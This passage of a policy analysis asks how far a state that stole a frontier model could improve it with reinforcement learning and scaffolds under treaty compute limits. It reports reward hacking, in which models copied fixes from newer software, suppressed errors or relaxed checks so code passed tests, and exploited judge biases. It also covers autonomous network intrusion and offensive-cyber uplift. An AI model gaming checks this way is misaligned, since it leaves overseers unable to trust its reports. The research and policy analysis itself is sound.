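The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute, partly because each rollout provides so little information. If the score is just pass or fail, the algorithm gets at most one bit from a rollout, even if the model wrote 50,000 tokens. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 300 billion active parameters on 830,000 such rollouts, which would provide at most 830,000 bits, or about 100 kilobytes. They would provide even less if most of the tasks were too hard or too easy, since a task that the model passes 1% of the time provides only 0.08 bits per attempt on average.

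The number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model improves, though. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most about 660 kilobytes of pass-or-fail information, yet its competition score rose by 62 points. A small amount of information can be enough if the model already has the skills and mostly has to learn when to use them. Ord's argument is a better reason to doubt that reinforcement learning could teach a model many new facts.

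Ord also argues that much of the recent improvement comes from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. On the hardest questions in a mathematics test, Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 points higher. Ord attributes 6 of those points to better answers of the same length and 28 to answers up to 30 times as long. By the same method, he attributes 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% of the gain on a mock mathematics competition to longer answers.

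He then used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare the gains from training the model more with the gains from running it longer. He estimated that developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer.

Epoch AI agrees that longer answers matter but gives little weight to the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts had only a few points and no numbers on their compute axes. Better methods can also change the slope a lot. On comparable tests, performance improved more than twice as fast with the method that Khatri and colleagues recommend as with GRPO. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models complete some long tasks that their predecessors couldn't do with any amount of extra computation.

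Results from 2026 support parts of both positions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model that lost reward during training if it reasoned for too long. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by reasoning longer again. So a model can keep much of its gain while using fewer tokens, although Muse Spark still needed longer reasoning for its best results.

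In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) gives an example of an improvement that longer answers don't explain. On 1,060 competition problems, Yang compared DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the model its developers had started from. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 60% to 68%, even though far fewer answers reached the 32,000-token limit. The starting model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

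How much a state could improve a stolen model with reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether the model already reasons at length. A base checkpoint generally doesn't, so the state could make the large gain that Ord describes. The final checkpoint of any recent frontier model does, so further improvement would have to come mostly from better reasoning. The state could also let the model write even longer answers, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't count this as training.

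### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it can already solve. Much of the debate is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 21% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first. The two models' curves of pass@k against k would therefore cross.

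In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the average score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

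The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce nearly all of the successful reasoning. They read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its correct answers.

ProRL, an experiment by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in the same year, led to the opposite conclusion. They reported that the trained model learned solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. According to Khatri and colleagues, the experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours.

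### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is that the tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. When Cheng and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, they found that reinforcement learning had usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. If a model can already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, further training can hardly raise pass@k and may lower it.

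How much reinforcement learning adds also depends on the training tasks. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, which reversed the effect on pass@1024 in a competitive programming test.

Some of the published crossings may also be partly artifacts of the test. Yang repeated the comparison for four of the models Yue and colleagues had used. The lines crossed for all four, but only one crossing was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after he corrected for the number of models tested. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% after reinforcement learning, but a drop that small could easily be noise.

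A test's token limit can create or hide a crossing. A base model often writes longer or less orderly answers, so a low limit cuts off more of its answers before they reach a conclusion, and these count as wrong. Yang found no crossing for DeepScaleR with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000, and a clear one with 32,000.

Some crossings, where the original model overtakes the trained one as attempts increase, are real. With the 32,000-token limit and new competition problems, Yang found significant crossings for two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and the released ProRL model. ProRL was 11.4 points ahead of its original with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss. Long training therefore didn't prevent ProRL from losing some mathematical ability, although the model may still have learned new strategies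 for other tasks.

Yang traced the losses to 2 or 3% of the problems that the original models could solve. On those problems, the trained models almost always gave the same wrong answer. For example, the model that ProRL was trained from solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

The evidence from larger commercial models is more favourable to reinforcement learning, but there is little of it. Meta reports that Muse Spark's pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily on its training problems, and Cursor reports that both average and best-of-k scores rose for its coding model Composer 2. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether Muse Spark would fall behind with more, since DeepScaleR fell behind only at 22 attempts and ProRL at 25.

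Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Cheng and colleagues classified the approaches that Qwen used before and after training, and found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that was absent from 16 of the original model's responses to the same question. The original model may still have been able to use it. If a model takes an approach 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in 16 responses. Similarly, in the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reinforcement learning led the model to choose correct moves on hard puzzles that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

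The mathematics results fit well with the view that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability. That view is less convincing as a general rule, because the BoxNet result is hard to dismiss and most of the detailed tests used short problems and models far below the frontier.

### What a thief could gain in each case

If Yue and colleagues are right, an analyst can estimate an upper limit on the adapted model's performance by giving the source model several hundred attempts at each task and counting the tasks it solves at least once. The state would probably fall well short of that limit. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

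Greater reliability could still be enough to surpass the source model on a single attempt. Suppose the source model completes a task 20% of the time and the state raises this to 50%. Someone with the source model could instead make eight attempts, with an 83% chance that at least one would succeed. But that person would need to recognise the successful attempt and tolerate the failures. Both conditions are easy to meet with code that a program can test. They are much harder to meet with an intrusion into a live network, where the first failed attempt may alert the defenders.

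The benefit could be larger on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raised that to 99% per step, the model would succeed 37% of the time. Real models can often notice and correct their mistakes, so the actual difference would usually be smaller. Even so, a state might be able to make the model considerably more useful without teaching it new skills.

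If Liu and colleagues are right, the source model's pass@k isn't a firm limit, but exceeding it may take a lot of compute. ProRL's 16,000 chip-hours would come to about 0.6 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP on H100s at 1 to 5% utilisation. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens would take 200 times as much, or 1.1 to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the post-training cap and far above the level at which the state must declare a run. A larger model might need fewer tokens, so this estimate could be too high.

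Help from a teacher may add new abilities with less compute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model a little guidance on problems where all of its attempts fail. Once some attempts succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning can build on them. This method raised pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone. Imitation can also help. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat the original model at every number of attempts they tested.

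If no model were stronger overall, the state could use one that was better in a single subject, or pay human experts to write solutions. But experts are slow and expensive compared with the chip time for 10^23 FLOP.

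## Checking whether the task can be scored

Reinforcement learning can improve a stolen model only on tasks where something can score the model's attempts. Mathematics, programming and much of cybersecurity meet this condition well, but most of biology, military planning and national strategy don't. In those fields, a state may run out of trustworthy scores long before it has used 10^23 FLOP.

### What a usable score needs

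Scores have to arrive quickly, because the algorithm needs them before it can update the weights. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had waited two days for a laboratory result, the waiting alone would have taken 57 years. Using fewer, larger steps reduces the waiting. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a run of 30 steps with about 25,000 attempts in each. A two-day wait per step would add only two months to that run, but the laboratory would have to carry out about 25,000 experiments at once.

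Scoring also has to be cheap. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 830,000 long attempts. The chip time would cost roughly $1 million to $6 million, assuming 1 to 5% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Even at $5 each, scoring the attempts would cost another $4 million.

The score must also be hard to cheat, because it is only a proxy for what the state wants and training reinforces anything that raises it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but real performance doesn't. Small scoring errors can do a lot of damage on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are, so training would mostly reinforce mistakes.

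The table gives rough ratings for different kinds of task.

| Task | Time to get a score | Cost of a score | Resistance to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | Under a second | Negligible | High |
| Programming with tests | Seconds to minutes | Low | Medium; tests have gaps and answers leak |
| Reproducing a known software flaw | Seconds to minutes | Low | High |
| Breaking into a simulated network | Hours, because attempts are long | Low once the network exists | Medium to high |
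| Biology exam questions | Under a second | Negligible | Low to medium |
| Molecules scored by a computer predictor | Seconds | Low | Low |
| Laboratory experiments | Hours to days | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | High, though results are noisy |
| Forecasts of real events | Days to months; immediate for past events | Low | Medium; luck and leaked answers |
| Simulated battles | Minutes to hours | Low | Low |
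| National strategy | Years | No clear score exists | Unknown |

### Mathematics and code

A mathematics problem with a known answer is close to ideal for scoring, but a program that only compares answers doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a correct guess. Formal proofs avoid this problem because proof checkers such as Lean verify every step.

In programming, where tests usually provide the score, developers can create tasks in bulk from the history of public software. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that started with 450,000 changes programmers had proposed to public projects. To become a task, a change had to make at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks. A state could use the same method on public code and on its own private code.

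But a model can pass the tests without doing the job. When Xiaomi asked its model to repair bugs in old versions of public software, the model sometimes downloaded a newer version and copied the repair. Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted leftover files that gave away answers, and had another AI agent look for further ways to cheat. The team repeated this process until the agent found no more. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, though this figure leaves out any cheating the auditors missed.

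Some shortcuts are harder to classify. When Xiaomi trained models without an extra grader, the models increasingly suppressed errors or relaxed checks to get their code through the tests. A state might not mind code that is awkward to maintain, but it would mind code that hides failures. Adding a grader is affordable, since grading took 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model, or about 44 cents an attempt. That model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

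### Cybersecurity

A computer can check the results of much hacking, as it can with programming. For example, it can detect whether software crashed or whether an intruder reached a protected file. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, the model must reproduce flaws that people have already confirmed in public software, and tens of thousands of these are available. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the score for such tasks "must be accurate, deterministic, and cheap". Xiaomi rejected AI judges because they gave different verdicts on the same attempt, and instead used a simple program that compares the crash with the record of the known flaw.

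Some defensive work is just as easy to score. *Minerva* (2026) describes training models to analyse cyber threat reports, using programs that score the models' answers by comparing them with standard labels.

Breaking into a whole network takes many steps, but it is easy to tell whether the model succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the best recent evidence of what models can do. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, with no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6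 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a thief would also try to remove. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users. So the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection on a live network. The institute still describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test measured.

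A state that stole GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore have formidable hacking skills before it did any training. It couldn't improve them much by training on Zero Energy, because GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, so training it on Zero Energy wouldn't help much either unless the state gave credit for partial progress. The state would need networks that the model can break into sometimes but not always. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did, so keeping up with an improving model could take a lot of work. Coding agents could probably help, and the state's own security agencies may already have suitable networks.

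### Biology and chemistry

Exam questions are the easiest way to score a model on biology because a program can grade a multiple-choice answer instantly. But a model can get better at exams by exploiting patterns in the questions, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect theirs did, without becoming more useful in a laboratory.

Software can check more than exam answers. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, trained ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 problems about designing, naming and making molecules. For most of these, a program could check the answer exactly, for instance by counting the atoms in a proposed molecule. For some tasks, such as making a molecule more soluble, another model predicted the property to produce the score. Where no accurate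 program or predictor existed, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions based on past experiments. These questions made up only 2.5% of the problems.

The gains were largest on open-ended tasks where software could check the answer. On every one of these tasks, ether0 beat the leading general-purpose models of the time and the human contractors who took the test. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. The researchers suggest that the open-ended gains were larger because they had far more of those problems, and because many had several right answers, which let the model explore without memorising one.

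The checks also accepted some of ether0's molecules that met the stated conditions but contained structures chemists consider undesirable. The researchers removed such answers from the data for one stage of training, but similar answers reappeared during the next stage of reinforcement learning. They then added a bonus for better molecules.

*Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) describes similar scoring software, which checks whether a molecule is chemically valid and whether it exceeds a set value on a formula for drug-likeness. *Logos* (2026) gives partial credit for nearly correct structures, so the model can learn from more of its failures. But a molecule can score well on a drug-likeness formula without treating any disease. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) addresses this problem by treating agreement with scientific labels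 as evidence about the science, and agreement with a predictor only as evidence that the model uses the predictor well.

Predictors are usually most reliable on molecules similar to those they were trained on. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the molecules with the highest predicted values, and some of those values will be wrong.

Experiments are much harder to game, but Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours or days. By contrast, a developer can grade 64 attempts at a coding task for very little money. At $500 each, 830,000 experiments would cost $415 million, at least 70 times as much as the chip time. Periodic Labs is building a large physical laboratory to supply rewards for training, and Medra plans a robotic one for biology. These labs may lower the cost of experiments. A state could also test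 only the most promising attempts, but it would need a predictor to choose them.

Scoring answers against records of past experiments requires no new experiments, but it works only for answers that somebody has already tested. Kourabi and Patel also warn that published results often contradict each other, even on basic questions.

### Wargames and forecasts

A state can't fight a war to test a military plan, so it would have to use a simulator. The simulator can score a plan in minutes, but only by its own rules. A model that trains on it for long enough will find plans that score well because those rules are wrong.

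This problem is older than modern AI. In 1981, computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won a national tournament in a wargame about fleets of spaceships. Its fleet was mostly small, slow, heavily armed ships that human players had not thought worth building. The organisers changed the rules for the next year, and Eurisko won again. Military simulators are more detailed, but they have many more rules that could be wrong. A plan might win only because the simulator's supplies never arrive late or its opponent always reacts the same way. Officers could correct such flaws when they noticed them, as Xiaomi did with its coding tasks, but they would have no quick way to test whether the corrected simulator was realistic.

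Military researchers are interested in adapting language models. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) says that Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications. They found that several institutions linked to China's military had trained models on the outputs of American ones. This kind of training doesn't require a score, because the model learns by imitation.

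Forecasting is more promising because the score comes from real events. The model gives a probability p that something will happen, and the outcome y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers usually use the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 synthetic ones. They averaged seven of its forecasts for each of 1,265 new questions, and these averages scored 0.190 (lower is better). The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and market prices scored 0.151. Training and averaging together therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

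Luck makes this kind of training difficult. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% gets a better average score than a forecast of 90% (0.21 versus 0.25, where lower is better). But in any one case, the 90% forecast has a 70% chance of getting the better score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse, because it can give a small gain as much weight as a large loss. With that division, 39.3% of the trained model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without it, 7.9% were, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for such output.

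Good questions are also scarce. Turtel and colleagues used each one only once, because a model that sees a question again learns the outcome rather than how to forecast. Older events may be useless because the model may already have read about them in pre-training, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. A state that had just stolen a new model might therefore have only a few months of usable public events. It could train on questions that are still open, as *FutureWorld* (2026) describes, but would have to wait for the answers. *Future-as-Label* (2026) likewise gives the model no reward until the event has resolved. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets several scores from each event by using forecasts from different earlier dates, though these all depend on the same outcome.

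*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that searched for its own evidence during training. The researchers used 2,113 questions, all of which resolved after the base model's release. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and the market scored 0.189. The difference between the two models is too small to mean much, though the paper presents it as beating the frontier, and both would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time. The test was hard, though, because the researchers excluded questions whose market odds were close to 0% or 100%.

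Other results look better. Afifi and colleagues report that another team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, after which it forecast slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 27.4 to 54.7 on a combined measure of direction and size, while Claude Fable 5 scored 48.0. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of that gain. The final model also got the direction right 78% of the time, which is so high that the test was probably easier than real trading.

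An excellent forecaster isn't necessarily a good strategist. A government deciding whether to offer a ceasefire needs to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. It can only do one of these, so forecasts about the other can't be scored.

### Grading by rubric or by another model

If no program can check an answer, developers often write a rubric, or list of criteria, and have an AI model grade the answer against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions rubrics for law, finance, science and consulting. An older alternative is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and predicts which answers they would prefer. Both methods are fast and cheap, but the model being trained can learn to exploit either one.

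*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias might be a preference for long answers, flattery, or answers that include a claim to be correct. Suppose the answers in a group vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's bias adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ignoring random error, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores. As the model improves, its answers may become more alike in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2 and that of the bias stays at 0.5, quality accounts for only 14% of the variance, and further training mostly teaches the model to exploit the judge's bias.

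This pattern has appeared in experiments. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a cheap judge graded every attempt, and a judge that cost 20 times as much checked the model occasionally. The expensive judge's scores rose and then fell, while the cheap judge's scores kept rising. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the same with learned reward models.

Developers can reduce the problem. *Rubric Dropout* proposes varying the rubric during training so that the model can't rely on simple templates, and *RubricArmor* proposes repairing weak rubrics before training starts. A state could also stop training when a better judge's scores began to fall, but it isn't clear who could be that judge for a plan to win a trade war or deter an invasion.

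Rubrics work best alongside an objective check. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for how the model worked. An attempt that fails the tests gets zero whatever its rubric scores, but strategic planning has no equivalent of these tests.

A model may find a way to cheat even when the right answer is known. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. In early experiments, the model consistently hacked its reward and gave incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of complete reasoning.

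### Whether skills carry over to unscored tasks

A state could also train on mathematics and code and hope that the model gets better at everything else. Skills transfer well between closely related subjects. Moonshot's Kimi models, for example, picked up hacking skills from general training. Skills can also transfer to unfamiliar software. Xiaomi trained its model with four sets of tools for coding agents, and the model's average success rate with three other sets rose from about 50% to 66%.

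Transfer to more distant subjects is less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 had a lot of reinforcement learning in mathematics and code, but Narayanan and colleagues found that it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of their chemistry tasks. Training on chemistry removed ether0's ability to hold an ordinary conversation, and they expect it to do poorly in inorganic chemistry, which its training hardly covered. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports another failure of transfer. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training also had mixed effects on performance in other subjects.

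General habits such as checking work, looking for evidence and persisting with a long task would probably help with strategy too, but the final checkpoint of a recent frontier model already has them.

### Whether scoring limits a state more than compute does

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, concludes that checking a model's work is now often a bigger obstacle to training such systems than making the model more capable. If this is also true for a thief, the treaty's limits on FLOP may matter less than how much of the model's work the thief can score.

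The size of published runs supports this in fields that are hard to score. The final phase of ether0's training used 384 H100s for four days, or about 1.3 to 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP at 1 to 5% utilisation. Repeating Afifi and colleagues' forecasting run on a model with 300 billion active parameters would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are below 10^22, so a state could do either without declaring it. To use 10^23 FLOP on forecasting, the state would need on the order of 100,000 questions, about 50 times as many as Afifi and colleagues had. These researchers may have stopped for other reasons, such as money, so the comparison is only suggestive.

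In programming and hacking, compute is probably the tighter limit. Xiaomi's larger model has 42 billion active parameters and processed 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens in each of the 30 training steps. That comes to about 3 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting grading or attention, which could add a lot because the attempts were so long. The programming score rose fairly steadily throughout the run, so more compute would probably have helped. Xiaomi has also published training tasks, scoring programs and reinforcement learning software, which a state could download. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling training environments in January 2026, and a copy of an ordinary website cost about $20,000. AI research, the ability that worries MIRI most, also consists largely of writing code and measuring the results.

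A state may have ways to score a model's work that companies lack, including classified records, military test ranges and experts with security clearances. Classified records could be especially useful for forecasting, because the outcomes of secret events wouldn't be in a stolen model's pre-training data. An intelligence agency might have thousands of old assessments with known results, but it could use each question only once. A model trained on one agency's files might also learn the agency's habits as well as what it got right.

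Experts could grade attempts directly. At half an hour each, grading 830,000 attempts would take about 415,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 210 people. A government could afford that, and could reduce the work by having the experts write rubrics instead. But many people would then know about the project, and any of them could tell a foreign government. Tests on military ranges are far too slow and expensive to score hundreds of thousands of attempts, though a few hundred tests could help correct a simulator.

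These advantages would probably help most in hacking, where scoring was already easy and a state has experienced teams, private tools and records of past operations. In biology, government laboratories face much the same costs and delays as private ones. In national strategy, experts would tend to reward plans that fit what they already believe, and it could take years to find out whether the experts were right.

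## Adding the effect of tools and scaffolds

A state can improve a stolen model's results with a scaffold without using any of the training compute the treaty allows, because Scher and colleagues count only processes that change the weights. In recent tests of the same model in different scaffolds, the gaps ranged from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points. Most of that improvement wouldn't put the state ahead of the model's owner, whose product already has a scaffold. The largest gaps also come from scaffolds that suit a model badly.

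The state would still need chips to run the model. If the model has 300 billion active parameters, 16 H100s at 1% utilisation could generate about 260 tokens a second, enough for roughly 450 attempts a day at 50,000 tokens each. The chips couldn't be used for training at the same time. Some treaty drafts also limit hardware regardless of its use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second (about 10,000 H100s) and that Aguirre would prohibit those faster than 10^20. Unlike a cap on training, such limits restrict large-scale use of a scaffold.

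### The main kinds of scaffold

Most scaffolds, also called harnesses, give the model tools. The model writes a command or a search term, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the details of a scaffold can matter. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used the question itself as its second search and missed the right page in all 128 attempts. With an improved scaffold that instead searched for a name found in the first search, the model answered correctly 122 times.

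Other scaffolds manage memory by replacing older text with a summary, since a model can read only a limited amount at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used summaries to let six frontier models work on a problem for millions of tokens. Raising the limit per problem from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

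A scaffold can also make several attempts and select one. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the open model MiniMax M3 four times on each of 45 software repair tasks. The model succeeded in 63% of attempts, but solved 82% of the tasks at least once. To get the full benefit, the state has to recognise the successful attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Resubmission added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was correct. Selection therefore works best on the tasks that are also easiest to score for reinforcement learning.

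Teams of agents divide the work among several copies of a model, or among different models. Poor organisation can apparently waste most of what a team's members can do. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a system at Cursor in which planner agents split up a job and worker agents carry out the pieces. Cursor had an old and a new version of the system, both using Grok 4.5, rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation. The new version passed 80% of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while the old one got so stuck that Cursor paused it before the second hour.

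### Compute-equivalent gain

A 10-point gain in mathematics is hard to compare with a 10-point gain in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with C operations, and would have needed C′ operations to reach the improved score by training alone. Then

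compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

GPT-3.5 with a scaffold called LATS, which explores many possible solutions and tests them, beat GPT-4 without it on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute, so LATS helped GPT-3.5 as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would have. They relied on published results rather than their own experiments, and those results often gave only a lower limit on the gain.

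| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS | over 10 in programming | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on some tests, none in translation | about 0.1% | no change |

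Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in pre-training compute would, and some were equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase. But a state shouldn't expect gains this large from a model stolen today. Frontier developers now train their models to reason at length and use tools, so a final checkpoint already includes much of the benefit. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from early reasoning models at around 10-fold on three tests, and the checkpoint already includes that gain too. The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model can't do at all without a scaffold, such as operating laboratory equipment, because no realistic amount of pre-training would produce the same result.

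Newer studies mostly report scores or prices instead. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that changing the scaffold could make it up to 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy, which they compare to two years of falling prices. However, they measured nearly everything against one general-purpose scaffold, and the gains might be smaller against a better one.

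Kim and colleagues' work allows a rough modern estimate. They had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite the scaffold for Qwen3-8B, then compared that model in its new scaffold with Qwen3-32B in the original one. When each model had one attempt per question, the smaller one did better on questions that require combining facts from several pages. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, the larger one took four times as much compute to train, so the new scaffold was equivalent to more than a fourfold increase in training compute.

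On the hard questions, though, the smaller model never overtook the larger one. Even after the researchers optimised the scaffold for hard questions, the smaller model solved 73% of them at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 78% for the larger model. A single figure for the compute-equivalent gain would not show this shortfall on hard questions.

### The same model in different setups

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 66.5% in Cursor's scaffold, while OpenAI reported 75.1%. OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the 89 tasks in Cursor's test, and Cursor counted them as failures. These refusals, rather than the scaffold, could explain up to 5.6 points of the 8.6-point gap. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored higher in Cursor's scaffold than its developer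 had reported.

Controlled comparisons are more informative. Zhang and colleagues ran open models in four general-purpose scaffolds, with the same tasks, permissions and resource limits. *Meta-Harness* (2026) compares an automatically designed scaffold with existing ones. The table shows the range for each model.

| Model | Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 66.5% | 75.1% | *Composer 2 Technical Report* |
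| Kimi K2.5 | Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | *Composer 2 Technical Report* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench | 29.8% | 37.6% | *Meta-Harness* |
| Kimi K2.7 | Terminal-Bench | 30.6% | 43.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.7 | 45 software repairs | 10.6% | 48.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45 software repairs | 31.1% | 36.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MiniMax M3 | Planning with very long texts | 12.7% | 87.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

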